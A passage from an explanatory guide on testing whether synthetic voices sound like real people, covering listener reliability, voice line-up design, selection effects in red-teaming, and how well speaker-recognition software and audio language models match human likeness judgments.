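2. For each pair of recordings, they calculated the share of "same" answers in each half.
3. They calculated the correlation, r, between the two sets of shares.
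4. They adjusted the result upwards, because each half contains only half of the listeners, with the Spearman-Brown formula: reliability = 2r / (1 + r).
5. They repeated the process 100 times and took the average.

The result was 0.705, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between the two halves.

This figure is also the noise ceiling, the most variation in listeners' answers that any model could explain. A model could perfectly predict the share of "same" answers that an unlimited number of listeners would give for each pair and still explain only 70.5% of the variation in Tang and Groh's data, because the other 29.5% is chance variation from asking a limited number of people. Software that explains 43% of the variation has therefore reached about 61% of the maximum (0.43 / 0.705).

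The ceiling depends on how many people answered. For pairs of separate real recordings of one speaker, with about 40 answers each, reliability was 0.87. For pairs with a clone of the same speaker, which had about 10 answers each, it was only 0.58. That looks as though people disagree more about clones. But a more general version of the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability with k times as many answers:

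k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability).

With four times as many answers, the reliability for clones would rise from 0.58 to about 0.85, almost the same as for real recordings, so most of the apparent difference comes from clones having fewer answers.

The same formula can estimate one listener's reliability from that of a group. Most of Tang and Groh's pairs had about 10 answers, so an overall reliability of 0.705 implies about 0.19 for one listener. This is the correlation expected between the answers of two people who each judged all the pairs. Individual ratings of other qualities can also be unreliable. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 50 listeners rated how real, trustworthy and dominant voices sounded. The reliability of their average ratings was above 0.73, but the reliability of one listener's ratings could still be as low as 0.05.

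Some of this disagreement arises because individual listeners are inconsistent. Nobody in Tang and Groh's study judged the same pair twice, but 118 listeners judged two morphs that mixed the same two speakers in the same proportions, using different source recordings. Their two answers agreed 66% of the time, while two different listeners would have agreed 58% of the time. The difference could plausibly be from 1 to 19 percentage points, so the data show that people have some consistent views of their own, but not how strong those views are.

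Reliability can also be low when listeners nearly all agree. For pairs of segments from the same recording, reliability was only 0.59, despite about 37 answers per pair. Nearly everyone answered "same" to all of these pairs, so the small differences between pairs were mostly chance. A red team that tests five candidate voices, none of which resembles the actor, could get a reliability near zero even if its judges agree almost perfectly.

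Listeners' answers can be highly reliable and still be wrong about who is speaking. For 17% of the pairs that contained two separate real recordings of the same person, most of Tang and Groh's listeners answered "different", and a new group would probably make most of the same mistakes. A likeness test needs to capture those shared mistakes, because the public would probably make them too.

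## How can a listening test avoid suggesting its own answer?

Judges who know whose voice they are supposed to hear are more likely to hear it, so a badly designed listening test adds its own errors to those the public would make.

### Expectation changes who people hear

*Hearing Voices* (Solan and Tiersma, 2003) reports that the phonetician Peter Ladefoged admitted failing to recognise his own mother's voice, from the word "hello" and from a full sentence. Using recordings from a tapped telephone, Ladefoged also showed that listeners who believe a person belongs to a certain group may mistake another member's voice for that person's. In a likeness test, the group might be film stars. A judge who knows that the complaint came from a film star has far fewer names to choose from than one who doesn't.

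The topic of a speech can also create an expectation. Researchers in Sweden asked people to pick out Carl Bildt, a former prime minister, from a set of voices that included a good impersonator. Listeners almost always picked Bildt when his voice was in the set. When it wasn't, almost all mistook the impersonator for him. The imitated speech was about politics, and later experiments found that the topic influenced whether listeners accepted an imitation as Bildt's voice.

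### One voice or several?

In a "showup", police present a single suspect and ask the witness whether this is the person. In a line-up, the suspect appears among people the police know to be innocent.

A voice showup helped convict Bruno Hauptmann of murdering the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby. Lindbergh had heard the kidnapper call out a few words in the dark, from at least 70 yards away. Twenty-nine months later he told a grand jury that it would be very difficult to pick a man by that voice. The district attorney then asked whether he would like to see "the man who kidnapped your son". The next morning Hauptmann repeated the words in front of Lindbergh, who identified the voice. The trial prompted the psychologist Frances McGehee to test how long people remember a stranger's voice. Her students picked the voice out of five 83% of the time after a day, but only 13% after five months.

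Two experiments compared showups with line-ups. *Face and voice identifications in showups and lineups* (Yarmey, Yarmey and Yarmey, 1994) tested people five minutes after a 15-second conversation with a young woman. Some heard one recorded voice (a showup), either hers or a very similar one. Others heard six voices (a line-up), which did or did not include hers. People performed poorly in both formats. *Earwitness identification over the telephone and in field settings* (Yarmey, 2003) used a similar design and found that the six-voice line-up was significantly better at preventing false identifications of the most similar voice.

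Part of that advantage comes from spreading wrong choices across more people. Suppose that 60% of witnesses will accept any voice that is roughly right. In a showup, all of them accuse the one innocent suspect. In a line-up of six equally plausible voices, their choices spread evenly, and only 10% of all witnesses accuse the suspect. The witnesses hear no better, but most of their wrong choices now fall on people known to be innocent, so investigators can see how much witnesses are guessing.

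### "Does this sound like her?"

After a public accusation, asking a listener whether a voice sounds like a named person is a showup, an identification procedure that presents only one candidate. The question supplies the name and one voice, and the listener may already know that other people heard a likeness. Solan and Tiersma describe a US case in which a federal court rejected an identification because the witness had heard only one tape, of one woman, and knew which answer the questioner needed.

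A tester can measure the effect of the suggestion by asking the same question about control voices. Suppose half the judges hear the candidate voice and 60% of them answer "yes", while the other half hear a control voice and 45% answer "yes". Most of the "yes" answers for the candidate would then be due to the question or the general type of voice. If only 5% had answered "yes" for the control, most of them would be due to the candidate voice.

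This comparison fails if judges recognise the candidate voice from the news. Many people heard Sky in reports that named Scarlett Johansson, so they might think of her because they remember those reports. A new script would not help, since judges would still recognise the voice. The tester should ask at the end whether judges had heard of the dispute, and report results separately for those who had. Running the test before release is much easier, because nobody has heard an accusation yet.

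A developer's own employees are poor judges for the same reason. Robson and McDougall describe an English case in which police officers who had arrested and interviewed the defendants then identified their voices on very poor covert recordings. The Court of Appeal said courts should treat such evidence with "great caution and great care". The Conversation's *Can criminal suspects be identified just by the sound of their voice?* warns that a listener can develop an expectation about who is speaking, so replaying the clip doesn't solve the problem.

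### How police build a voice line-up

In England and Wales, police call a voice line-up a "voice parade". McDougall, in *Ear-catching versus eye-catching?*, describes how a phonetician prepares one:

1. The phonetician listens to the suspect's police interview and advises against a line-up if the voice is too unusual.
2. The phonetician cuts short, neutral phrases from the interview, such as "about half past three", and joins them in a jumbled order so that they don't tell a story.
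3. Police supply at least 20 interviews from unrelated cases, with people of similar age and ethnic, regional and social background. The phonetician chooses eight of these people as "foils", the equivalent of control voices.
4. Listeners who know nothing about the case rate how different each of the 36 possible pairs of voices sounds, on a nine-point scale. A statistical method turns the ratings into a map on which similar voices lie close together. No voice should be far from the rest.
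5. Other listeners, called mock witnesses, read a summary of the case and rate how likely each clip is to come from an interview about that crime. If the suspect's clip gets an extreme rating, something other than memory is giving the suspect away.
6. The phonetician prepares the line-up in three random orders.

The fourth step is McDougall's own practice and is not in the official guidelines, which date from 2003.

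Mock witnesses can also show how many voices are plausible choices. A common measure, Tredoux's E, is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each voice's share of the choices. If mock witnesses choose nine voices equally often, E is 9. If half of them choose one voice and the rest choose evenly among the other eight, E is about 3.6, which means the line-up effectively offers fewer than four plausible choices.

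In *Hersey*, an English robbery case from the 1990s, police recorded 11 foils reading aloud an extract from the defendant's interview and put these recordings in a voice line-up with the defendant's original, natural speech. *The ‘IVIP’ Project* (McDougall, Saunders and Smith) says that people can tell reading from natural speech fairly easily. The witness also already knew the defendant's voice, but the Court of Appeal allowed the evidence. A red team would make a mistake similar to the police's by placing one synthetic candidate among eight human voices.

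The person running a voice line-up should not know which voice is the suspect's, because a pause or change of tone could reveal it. Online software can play the clips in a listening test, but an employee who answers judges' questions could still give a hint, so that employee should not know which voice is the candidate either.

### How accurate are voice line-ups?

The UK's Improving Voice Identification Procedures project (IVIP) has tested many of these design choices. In *Evaluating Earwitness Identification Procedures*, Smith, Roeser and colleagues played 533 people a one-minute recording of a man discussing a crime. The listeners did a word search for five minutes and then heard a line-up of nine voices in 15-second clips. All the speakers were young men with the same southern English accent.

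| Line-up | Chose the right voice | Chose a wrong voice | Said "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target voice included | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| Target voice left out | not possible | 79% | 21% |

When the target's voice was missing from the line-up, 79% of listeners still chose someone. Each line-up had nine voices, so on average about 9% of listeners wrongly chose each one. Some judges in a likeness test will likewise choose a candidate voice even when it is harmless.

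Listeners were also confident when they were wrong. In a second experiment, their average confidence was about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, although fewer than half found the target when it was present. A red team should test whether confident judges are more accurate before giving them more weight.

All listeners could answer that the perpetrator was not present, but some also read a warning that a wrong choice could lead to a wrongful conviction. With this stronger warning, the share who chose someone from a line-up without the perpetrator fell from 85% to 73%. Smith and colleagues saw the warning as a simple way to protect innocent suspects. But in a further IVIP study, stronger warnings also reduced correct choices, and listeners who read them could no longer tell the perpetrator from the foils better than chance. McDougall and colleagues now recommend saying only that the perpetrator "may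 or may not be present". Judges in a likeness test should get an equally plain instruction, with no mention of lawsuits or harm to an actor.

Other choices matter less. In an experiment with 270 listeners, described on the University of Cambridge's *Strand 1* page, 15-second clips worked about as well as 60-second ones. Listeners were also about equally accurate with six voices and nine. McDougall and colleagues still prefer nine, because a witness who guesses among nine voices and "not present" has a 10% chance of choosing an innocent suspect, compared with about 14% for six voices. An earlier experiment found that listeners did better answering after each voice than at the end, but the later IVIP experiments found no difference in accuracy.

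These results come from people trying to remember a stranger they had heard once, so the percentages are a poor predictor of how listeners would do with a voice they know. The tendency to choose someone may still carry over.

### Choosing control voices

The choice of controls can decide the result. If a developer picks controls that sound as much like the actor as possible, judges will name the actor for those too, and the candidate will look harmless. Controls that sound too unlike the actor will make the candidate look harmful.

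A reasonable compromise, proposed here, is to write a short description of the candidate voice before choosing any controls. It might specify an American woman in her thirties with a general American accent and a friendly, conversational manner. Someone who does not know the target person then picks eight voices at random, as controls, from those that fit the description. An auditor checks the records to confirm that none was made to imitate the target. The controls should come from the same speech system as the candidate, with the same settings.

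The controls should also sound equally suited to the role. *Improving Voice Identification Procedures Experimental Data, 2019-2024* reports that the voices people chose most often from line-ups were also those listeners rated more negatively on traits such as criminality. Judges looking for a film star may likewise choose the most polished voice. A red team can adapt the mock-witness check by asking people who don't know the actor which voice best fits a brief description of him or her. If they favour the candidate voice, the controls need replacing.

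Some candidate voices will be so unusual that no suitable controls exist. A phonetician would advise police not to hold a line-up for such a voice, but a red team still has to test it, because unusual voices may be the easiest to recognise. The team should rely on open naming and state that it had no close controls.

### A protocol for a candidate voice

This kind of test has no accepted standard. The protocol proposed here has three stages. Judges learn more at each stage, so the software should not let them change earlier answers.

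| Stage | What judges hear | What they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open naming | The candidate and eight controls, one at a time in random order | Whom, if anyone, does each voice bring to mind? |
| Line-up | New clips of the same nine voices, in a new random order | Which voice, if any, sounds like the target person? |
| Similarity ratings | Each of the nine voices beside a genuine recording of the target person | How alike are the two voices, from 1 to 7? |

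The target person's name first appears in the second stage. The first stage also needs to include all nine voices, because judges who had heard only the candidate might choose it in the line-up just for being familiar. Naming an actor for one voice can also influence the answers for later voices, so the tester should check whether the result holds among judges who heard the candidate first.

The line-up should not include the target person's real voice, because the public usually hears a product without the original beside it. In the Bildt experiment, the impersonator rarely fooled listeners who could also hear the real politician. A separate group of judges can hear the line-up with a deliberate clone, made with the target person's permission, in place of the candidate. If only half of them choose the clone, then 30% choosing the candidate is a more serious finding than it seems.

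**Scripts.** A developer can make all nine voices read the same words, whereas police have to work with whatever a suspect said. The script should not contain a catchphrase or refer to a famous role or anything about the target person's life or job. To check it, the tester can show people the text without audio and ask whom they imagine saying it. If several name the target, the script needs changing. Clips of about 15 seconds are sensible. A single word is too short, since in one experiment that Solan and Tiersma cite, people identified very familiar voices from "hello" only 47% to 60% of the time.

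To find listeners who know a particular actor's voice, the tester can play recruits real clips of 20 public figures, including the actor, a few days before the test and ask them to name each one. Those who name the actor correctly join the familiar group. Asking recruits directly whether they know the actor's voice would reveal the purpose of the test. This screening doesn't work when the target is a private person, because the person's friends will guess the purpose. The tester should then invite everyone on a list of the person's colleagues, for example, rather than only those who have already noticed a likeness.

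A separate group of unfamiliar listeners can show what happens when people have heard the target person only briefly. After the naming stage, they hear a minute of genuine speech, do an unrelated task for five minutes and then take the line-up, much as Smith and colleagues' listeners did. The tester should not average their results with those of the familiar group, because the combined figure would depend on how many listeners of each kind were recruited.

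Smith and colleagues screened listeners for headphones and removed those who reported uncorrected hearing problems. A likeness test should do the same unless its audience will use loudspeakers. It should also include attention checks and play one of the nine voices twice. At the end, judges should say what they thought the test was about.

Suppose that 90 familiar listeners take the line-up. If 27 choose the candidate, 36 choose one of the eight controls and 27 choose nobody, the candidate's share is 30%, six times the average control's 5%. The tester should also report the most popular control's share. If 9 listeners chose that control, its share is 10%, and the candidate's is only three times as large.

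### Finding the outputs to test

A voice model can produce an unlimited number of clips, but a listening test covers only the clips that judges hear, so red teamers have to choose which ones to test. They should collect at least three groups and keep them separate.

The first group is a random sample of ordinary use, such as answering questions, reading messages and telling stories. It shows what most users will hear.

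The second comes from requests that describe a person without naming anyone, for instance by profession, age, accent and manner of speaking. A system that refuses to imitate a named actor may still produce a similar voice from a description. These requests may be rare, so their results can't be averaged with those for ordinary use.

The third comes from long conversations, in which the voice may gradually drift from its preset. Testers can take clips from the beginning, middle and end, including moments when the mood changes, because mood can greatly affect who listeners recognise. In an experiment that Solan and Tiersma describe, 120 people overheard an angry voice for about 12 seconds and later tried to find it among five voices. Of those who did not expect a test, 22 out of 30 succeeded when the speaker still sounded angry, but only 4 out of 30 did when she sounded calm. Guessing would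 have produced about 6 correct answers. Testing only calm speech could therefore miss a likeness.

### The highest score is partly luck

Suppose that red teamers play each of 500 clips to ten familiar listeners, and that every clip is equally harmless, with each listener having a 10% chance of naming the actor. For most clips, at most one listener will name the actor. But there is a 99.8% chance that four or more listeners will name the actor for at least one clip, and a 56% chance that five or more will. The team could then report that half its listeners heard the actor in the worst clip, when the true rate for that clip is 10%.

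This is a selection effect. The team chose the clip for its high score, which could reflect a strong likeness, chance differences in who listened, or both. The remedy is to play the clip to new listeners, mixed in with controls, without telling them why the team chose it. In this example, about one in ten new listeners would name the actor on average.

Rejudging is just as necessary when some clips really are harmful. Suppose that 10 of the 500 have a true rate of 50% and the rest have a rate of 10%. About seven clips will get five or more namings, and about six of those will be truly harmful. The search has worked, but the highest-scoring harmful clip will typically get seven or eight namings out of ten, which overstates its true rate of 50%. New listeners can confirm that the clip is harmful and give a more accurate estimate of its rate.

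The new listeners must hear the original recording, since generating the clip again could produce a different voice. The team should also publish the second-round result for every clip it retested, because reporting only the highest new score would again favor clips that scored high by chance.

The worst of 500 clips from the candidate voice will probably sound more like the actor than one random clip from a control voice. To find out whether the candidate's worst clips are unusual, the team has to generate the same number of clips from a control voice, using the same requests, and then rejudge the control's highest scorers too.

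The final report should give the typical rate and the worst confirmed case separately. For example, 6% of familiar listeners might name the actor after hearing a random clip from ordinary use, compared with 4% for the controls, while 48% of new listeners name the actor after hearing the worst clip. The team should also report that it found this clip after searching 500, and what kind of request produced it. An average of all the clips would hide the 48%, and giving only the 48% would suggest that users hear the actor every time they use the product.

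## Can software replace listeners?

Recruiting a listening panel for every synthetic voice is slow and expensive, so developers often use a similarity score instead. This assumes that a model that is good at telling speakers apart is also good at measuring how similar their voices sound. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how speech generation researchers pick a model with a low equal error rate (EER) at deciding whether two recordings come from the same speaker, then use its similarity scores in place of listeners' ratings.

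The assumption is plausible because a model that confuses men's voices with women's can't measure finer differences. But speaker-recognition models usually learn only from labels of who spoke. Two brothers who sound alike are labeled "different", as are two strangers who sound nothing alike, so training lowers the similarity scores of both pairs.

### Accuracy and likeness

In *VoxSim* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 12 people rated about 41,600 pairs of celebrity recordings from 1 ("definitely different speakers") to 6 ("definitely the same speaker"). The researchers compared these ratings with the scores of two speaker-recognition models. The model with the lower equal error rate (0.43%, against 0.96%) matched the ratings slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.77.

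Two models are too few to settle the question, so Chen and colleagues combined five model designs with seven training objectives and trained each of the 35 configurations three times. They correlated each model's similarity scores with the VoxSim ratings, using only the 16,905 pairs of different speakers. With same-speaker pairs included, a "model" that gave every same-speaker pair a 1 and every other pair a 0 would have reached a correlation of 0.715 without measuring any degree of similarity.

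The correlation between models' EERs and how well they matched listeners was +0.07. If the assumption were right, it would be strongly negative, because models with lower EERs would match listeners better. Within a single model design, the correlation ranged from −0.68 to +0.61, and none of these figures was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The training objective mattered much more. A classification objective gives each training speaker a fixed point and pulls that speaker's recordings towards it and away from other speakers' points. A prototypical objective averages some of a speaker's recordings and pulls another recording of that speaker closer to this average than to other speakers' averages. In ECAPA-TDNN, a common design, switching from classification to prototypical training raised the correlation with listeners' judgments from 0.11 to 0.41, while the EER stayed at 1.47%.

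All 35 configurations had EERs between about 1% and 6%, so the experiment doesn't show that a poor speaker-recognition model would match listeners just as well. Tang and Groh tested a wider range of models against listeners' same-or-different answers. Six models trained on speaker labels had EERs from 1.5% to 12% on real recordings, and all six predicted the answers better than five general speech models with EERs from 26% to 38%. But the best predictor, resemblyzer, had the highest EER of the six. A red team can therefore use EER to rule out weak models, but not to choose among good ones.

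### Effective dimensionality

Chen and colleagues found that a different property tracked the match with listeners almost perfectly. Effective dimensionality measures how many independent directions a model uses to spread speakers apart. To calculate it, they averaged each speaker's embeddings and measured the variance λ of these averages along each independent direction. The formula is

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

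If speakers vary equally in four directions, the result is 4. If the variances are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 13² / 103, or about 1.6, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

Across the 35 configurations, effective dimensionality ranged from 18 to 98, and models with lower dimensionality matched listeners' judgments better (the correlation was −0.95). Chen and colleagues point to earlier research in which a few dimensions were enough to describe how people judge voice similarity. A model that spreads speakers over 98 dimensions may pick up many differences that listeners don't notice or don't care about.

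To test whether reducing the number of directions improves the match, the researchers retrained ECAPA-TDNN with shorter embeddings. The objective that had matched listeners worst changed the most:

| Numbers in each embedding | Effective dimensionality | Correlation with listeners | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 98.3 | 0.08 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 23.9 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.50 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 20.5% |

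The model that matched people best did so at a large loss of accuracy. Its EER of 20.5% is close to the 17.7% that Ahn and colleagues' raters achieved, so it made about as many mistakes as they did.

This result may not carry over to likeness testing. A model with an effective dimensionality of 1.5 can represent little more than one or two broad contrasts, such as high and low voices. That could be enough to rank random pairs of celebrities, some of whom sound obviously different, but it would be much less useful for comparing an actress with 50 other women of her age and accent. Chen and colleagues don't report results for speakers matched in this way. The data have limits too. Most pairs had only one or two ratings, and Ahn and colleagues removed pairs on which raters differed by more than three points, though a likeness test should record such disagreement.

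### How many listeners is a model worth?

Tang and Groh matched their speakers by sex, age bracket and broad accent group. Resemblyzer explained 61% of the variation that any model could have explained, given the noise in the listeners' answers. It agreed with the majority on 79% of pairs, compared with 73% for the average listener, and did better than 72% of individual listeners. This comparison slightly favours Resemblyzer, because Tang and Groh used majority answers about other speakers to set its cutoff, while the listeners had no such help.

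Resemblyzer is about as informative as a panel of six or seven listeners, which is a more useful comparison than a single listener because a red team would not normally rely on one. With a reliability of about 0.19 for one listener, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average answer of six listeners explains about 58% of the variation in the average answer an unlimited number of listeners would give, and that of seven about 62%. Resemblyzer explains 61%.

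The figure is lower for pairs of real recordings from different people, which matter most in a dispute about a soundalike. On these pairs, resemblyzer explained only about 32% of what it could have, making it equivalent to about three listeners. ECAPA-TDNN, which has an EER of 1.6%, explained about 16% and was equivalent to about one listener.

One advantage of software is that it gives the same two recordings the same score every time. But it also repeats its errors, so running a model again doesn't reduce them the way adding listeners reduces chance errors in a panel. If a model gives too little weight to a rasp that every fan would recognise, it will do so for every candidate voice. Using several models helps less than it might seem, because the scores of Tang and Groh's six speaker-recognition models were strongly correlated with each other (0.73 to 0.96).

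Some people may also get less protection than others. Ten of the eleven models matched listeners least well for the same one of the five accent groups. Each group had only 20 speakers, so this may be partly chance, but a red team should check its own model for such gaps.

The listeners in all these comparisons mostly didn't know the speakers. A speaker embedding contains no information about whether the public knows a voice or what role people associate with it, so the software can't predict whom a voice will bring to mind.

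### Synthetic voices need their own scale

Resemblyzer's raw similarity scores were on average 34 percentage points higher than the share of listeners who answered "same". After Tang and Groh calibrated the scores, converting them into probabilities that most listeners would answer "same", the average error was about 3 points.

But the calibration data have to include synthetic voices. Tang and Groh fitted a straight line to the 900 pairs of real recordings to predict the share of "same" answers from the score, then applied it to 8,900 pairs that contained a clone or a blend of two clones. The line was too steep for all eleven models. With resemblyzer, a 0.1 rise in the score went with roughly 25 percentage points more "same" answers for real recordings, but only about 19 more for synthetic ones. At high scores, the line therefore overstated how often listeners would accept a synthetic voice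 as the real person.

For a safety check, overestimating likeness is less dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads to unnecessary listening tests rather than missed likenesses. But a developer can't count on the software always overestimating, because nearly all the synthetic voices came from one company's system. A test with a second system had only 60 pairs, too few to tell whether the gap would be the same size.

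### Do larger models do better?

Speech foundation models learn from very large collections of speech and are used for many tasks, such as transcription and speech generation. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 speech and audio models with human similarity ratings for 100 Japanese speakers and 52 women speaking English. Each rating was for two speakers of the same sex, so a model could not do well just by separating men from women.

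The models only partly matched the ratings, and some did much better than others. Larger models matched slightly worse once the researchers controlled for design and training data. Encoders, which analyse incoming speech, matched much better than decoders, which produce output. Further training for transcription worsened the match in a model's later layers, probably because the model learned to ignore differences between speakers that don't affect the words.

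Kishi and colleagues also found that models trained on labelled data, such as transcripts, matched listeners better than models trained on unlabelled speech. But in Tang and Groh's study, Whisper, which learned from transcribed speech, matched listeners least well of the eleven models, behind four trained on unlabelled speech. Kishi and colleagues averaged ten recordings of each speaker, while Tang and Groh compared single recordings. A red team would be unwise to choose a model by its type or size without testing it on the kind of clips it will score.

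*Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. The study compared similarity scores from 18 speaker-recognition models with ratings from 40 listeners, who heard ten women speaking Cantonese and English. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.57, and both listeners and models gave lower similarity scores when the language changed between recordings. However, in 40 of the 220 pairs, both recordings came from the same speaker, which can raise a correlation, as Chen and colleagues describe. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found no significant correlation between seven models and listeners when it controlled the comparisons closely.

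An obvious remedy is to train the software on listeners' ratings. When Ahn and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN further on VoxSim ratings, its correlation with ratings of new speakers rose from 0.77 to 0.83. It also rose from 0.51 to 0.56 on a separate set that included synthetic speech and was not used in training. A correlation of 0.56 still leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

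### Asking an audio language model

Audio language models accept sound as well as text, so a tester can ask one whether two voices belong to the same person. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked six of these models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. On a standard set of celebrity recordings, equal error rates ranged from 23% for OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model to 45% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Guessing would give 50%.

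People do not do much better than an EER of 23% on recordings from this collection. Ahn and colleagues cite EERs of 26.5% for crowdworkers and 15.8% for speaker-recognition researchers. But software with a similar error rate may make different errors. The GPT-4o model named the speaker's sex correctly 97% of the time, and its EER rose to 39% on a harder set in which both speakers were of the same sex. It seems to have relied on the kind of broad differences that a likeness test deliberately removes.

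Adding text can also make these models worse at judging sound. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell if one speaker's voice stayed the same throughout a conversation. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers added a transcript of the other speakers' words, its success rate at detecting a switch between a man's and a woman's voice fell from 72% to 47%. With the transcript, several other models missed nearly all such switches. A tester who uses such a model should therefore not give it transcripts, and certainly not the target person's name.

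The models were better at comparing voices than at judging a single voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the closest match among three voices 82% of the time. But when it had to choose among a genuine recording and three clones of the same person, it agreed with people's first choice only 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another test, *AudioJudge* (2025), people identified speakers correctly 83% of the time, and an audio model did so 70% of the time.

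*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with human raters on many aspects of synthetic speech. The models did best when the question had a stated correct answer, such as whether a voice read out the right number. They matched people especially poorly on whether a voice still sounded like the same speaker when it became furious or very slow. The researchers, who work for the voice AI company Hume AI, recommend automatic judges for screening but human ratings for voice identity.

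Extra training helps here too, but the gains can shrink when the recordings or the language of the question change. In *TS-SP*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) reduced one model's equal error rate (EER) from 32% to 4.4%. On recordings of Chinese celebrities, the model's EER was 16.7%, and at its default cutoff it answered "same" for 65% of pairs of different speakers. On the original recordings, asking the question in Chinese instead of English raised false alarms from 6% to 20%.

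Newer systems have replaced many of the models in these tests and may do better. A developer who wants to use one as a judge should first compare its judgments with those of listeners on voices of the same sex, age and accent.

### Software as a first screen

The evidence supports using software to decide which likenesses people should check. Suppose a developer compares each candidate voice with recordings of 1,000 people whose voices it wants to protect. A false alarm means flagging a person whom listeners would not hear in the voice. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software will wrongly flag about 10 people per candidate (0.01 × 1,000), and almost certainly at least one. Five preset voices will produce about 50 false alarms. Arizona State's comparison of Sky with 600 actresses had the same problem.

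Most flags will be wrong even if the software is good. If one candidate in 20 resembles a protected person and the software catches 90% of these likenesses, 20 candidates will produce about 200 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct flags. A flag therefore justifies running a listening test but not rejecting the voice.

A stricter cutoff would reduce the false alarms but miss more likenesses. Tang and Groh's results allow a rough estimate of this trade-off. If one takes a pair of recordings that most listeners called the same person and a pair that most called different people, resemblyzer gives the first pair the higher score 87% of the time. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the results against 1,000 people would be:

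| False-alarm rate | False alarms per candidate | Likenesses missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 76% |
| 5% | 50 | 52% |
| 10% | 100 | 37% |

The real miss rates may be lower. Most of the majorities came from only about ten answers each, so some of the apparent misses are noise, and a mixed group of 1,000 people would include many who are easy to rule out. Even so, a developer should not approve a voice just because the software flagged nobody.

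The screen still saves a lot of work. Testing one candidate against 1,000 people, with 30 familiar listeners for each, would take 30,000 listening sessions. Testing it against only the people flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate would take about 1,500, or fewer if some listeners know several of the voices.

No accepted standard exists for such a screen. The procedure proposed here has five steps:

1. Generate a varied set of voices with the speech system that the product will use. Include clones made with permission, blends of two voices and voices that imitate nobody.
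2. Ask listeners to compare these voices with real people of the same sex, age and accent, and fit a formula that converts the software's scores into shares of listeners.
3. Test the formula on speakers whom the developer did not use to fit it, and choose the cutoff from the miss rate that the developer can accept.
4. Send every flagged person to a listening test with familiar listeners. Run open naming on every candidate too, including those with no flags.
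5. Play listeners a random sample of the pairs that the software did not flag, to estimate how many likenesses it missed.

The sample in the last step has to be fairly large. If listeners hear no likeness in 60 unflagged pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, or nearly 50 of the roughly 950 people the software cleared for a typical candidate. With 300 pairs, the upper limit falls to about 1%, or nine or ten people.

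The developer should also keep the screening software separate from the process that creates the voices. If engineers adjust a voice until its score drops below the cutoff, they may change only features that the software measures and listeners barely notice. The voice would then pass the screening but still sound like the actor.

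## How should many judgments be combined?

After a listening test, the tester must combine dozens of answers into a result, and the right method depends on the question. If judges are deciding whether two recordings come from the same speaker, there is a correct answer, and a good method finds it more often than a single judge would. If the tester wants to know how many people will think a synthetic voice sounds like a particular actor, the disagreement between judges is part of the result. Researchers developed most of the methods below for questions with a correct answer, so a method that works well for identifying speakers may still be wrong for a likeness test.

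### Five judges and one pair of recordings

Suppose five judges compare two recordings and each gives a likelihood ratio, where a number above 1 favours the recordings being of the same speaker. The tester also knows how often each judge has answered "same" in the past.

| Judge | Likelihood ratio | Answer | "Same" rate for same-speaker pairs | "Same" rate for different-speaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
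| A | 2 | Same | 90% | 80% |
| B | 2 | Same | 90% | 80% |
| C | 5 | Same | 80% | 40% |
| D | 1/10 | Different | 80% | 10% |
| E | 1/20 | Different | 60% | 20% |

Six ways of combining these invented answers give conflicting results.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 of 5 | Same |
| Mean | (2 + 2 + 5 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 5 = 1.83 | Same |
| Geometric mean | (2 × 2 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.05)^(1/5) = 0.63 | Different |
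| Calibrated pooling | log₁₀ LR = 0.5 + 1.5 × (−0.2), so LR = 1.6 | Same |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | 1.125 × 1.125 × 2 × 0.222 × 0.5 = 0.28 | Different |
| Discussion to consensus | None | Depends on who persuades whom |

A majority vote ignores how strongly each judge leans. The arithmetic mean of the judges' ratios takes this into account, but it gives too much weight to ratios above 1. Ratios of 20 and 1/20 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, yet their arithmetic mean is about 10, which clearly favours "same". Their geometric mean is 1, which favours neither answer.

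The geometric mean, 0.63, is the fifth root of the product of the five ratios. The product is 0.1, which is much stronger evidence for two speakers. Multiplying would be right if the judges supplied five independent pieces of evidence, but they all listened to the same two recordings.

Calibrated pooling takes the geometric mean, whose logarithm is −0.2, and calibrates it as a laboratory would calibrate a system's score. In this example, two corrections together reverse the verdict: the 0.5 corrects for judges who lean towards "different", and the 1.5 corrects for averages that understate the strength of the evidence.

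The weighted method counts each answer according to how informative it has been. Judge A says "same" to nearly everything, so a "same" from A means little (0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125). Judge D rarely says "different" about a same-speaker pair, so a "different" from D counts for much more (0.2 / 0.9 = 0.222).

Often the tester has no correct answers from which to calculate these rates. Dawid and Skene published a way round this in 1979, for doctors who had assessed the same patients. Applied to voices, it works roughly as follows:

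1. Take the majority answer for each pair as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates against those answers.
3. Recalculate the probable answer for each pair, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

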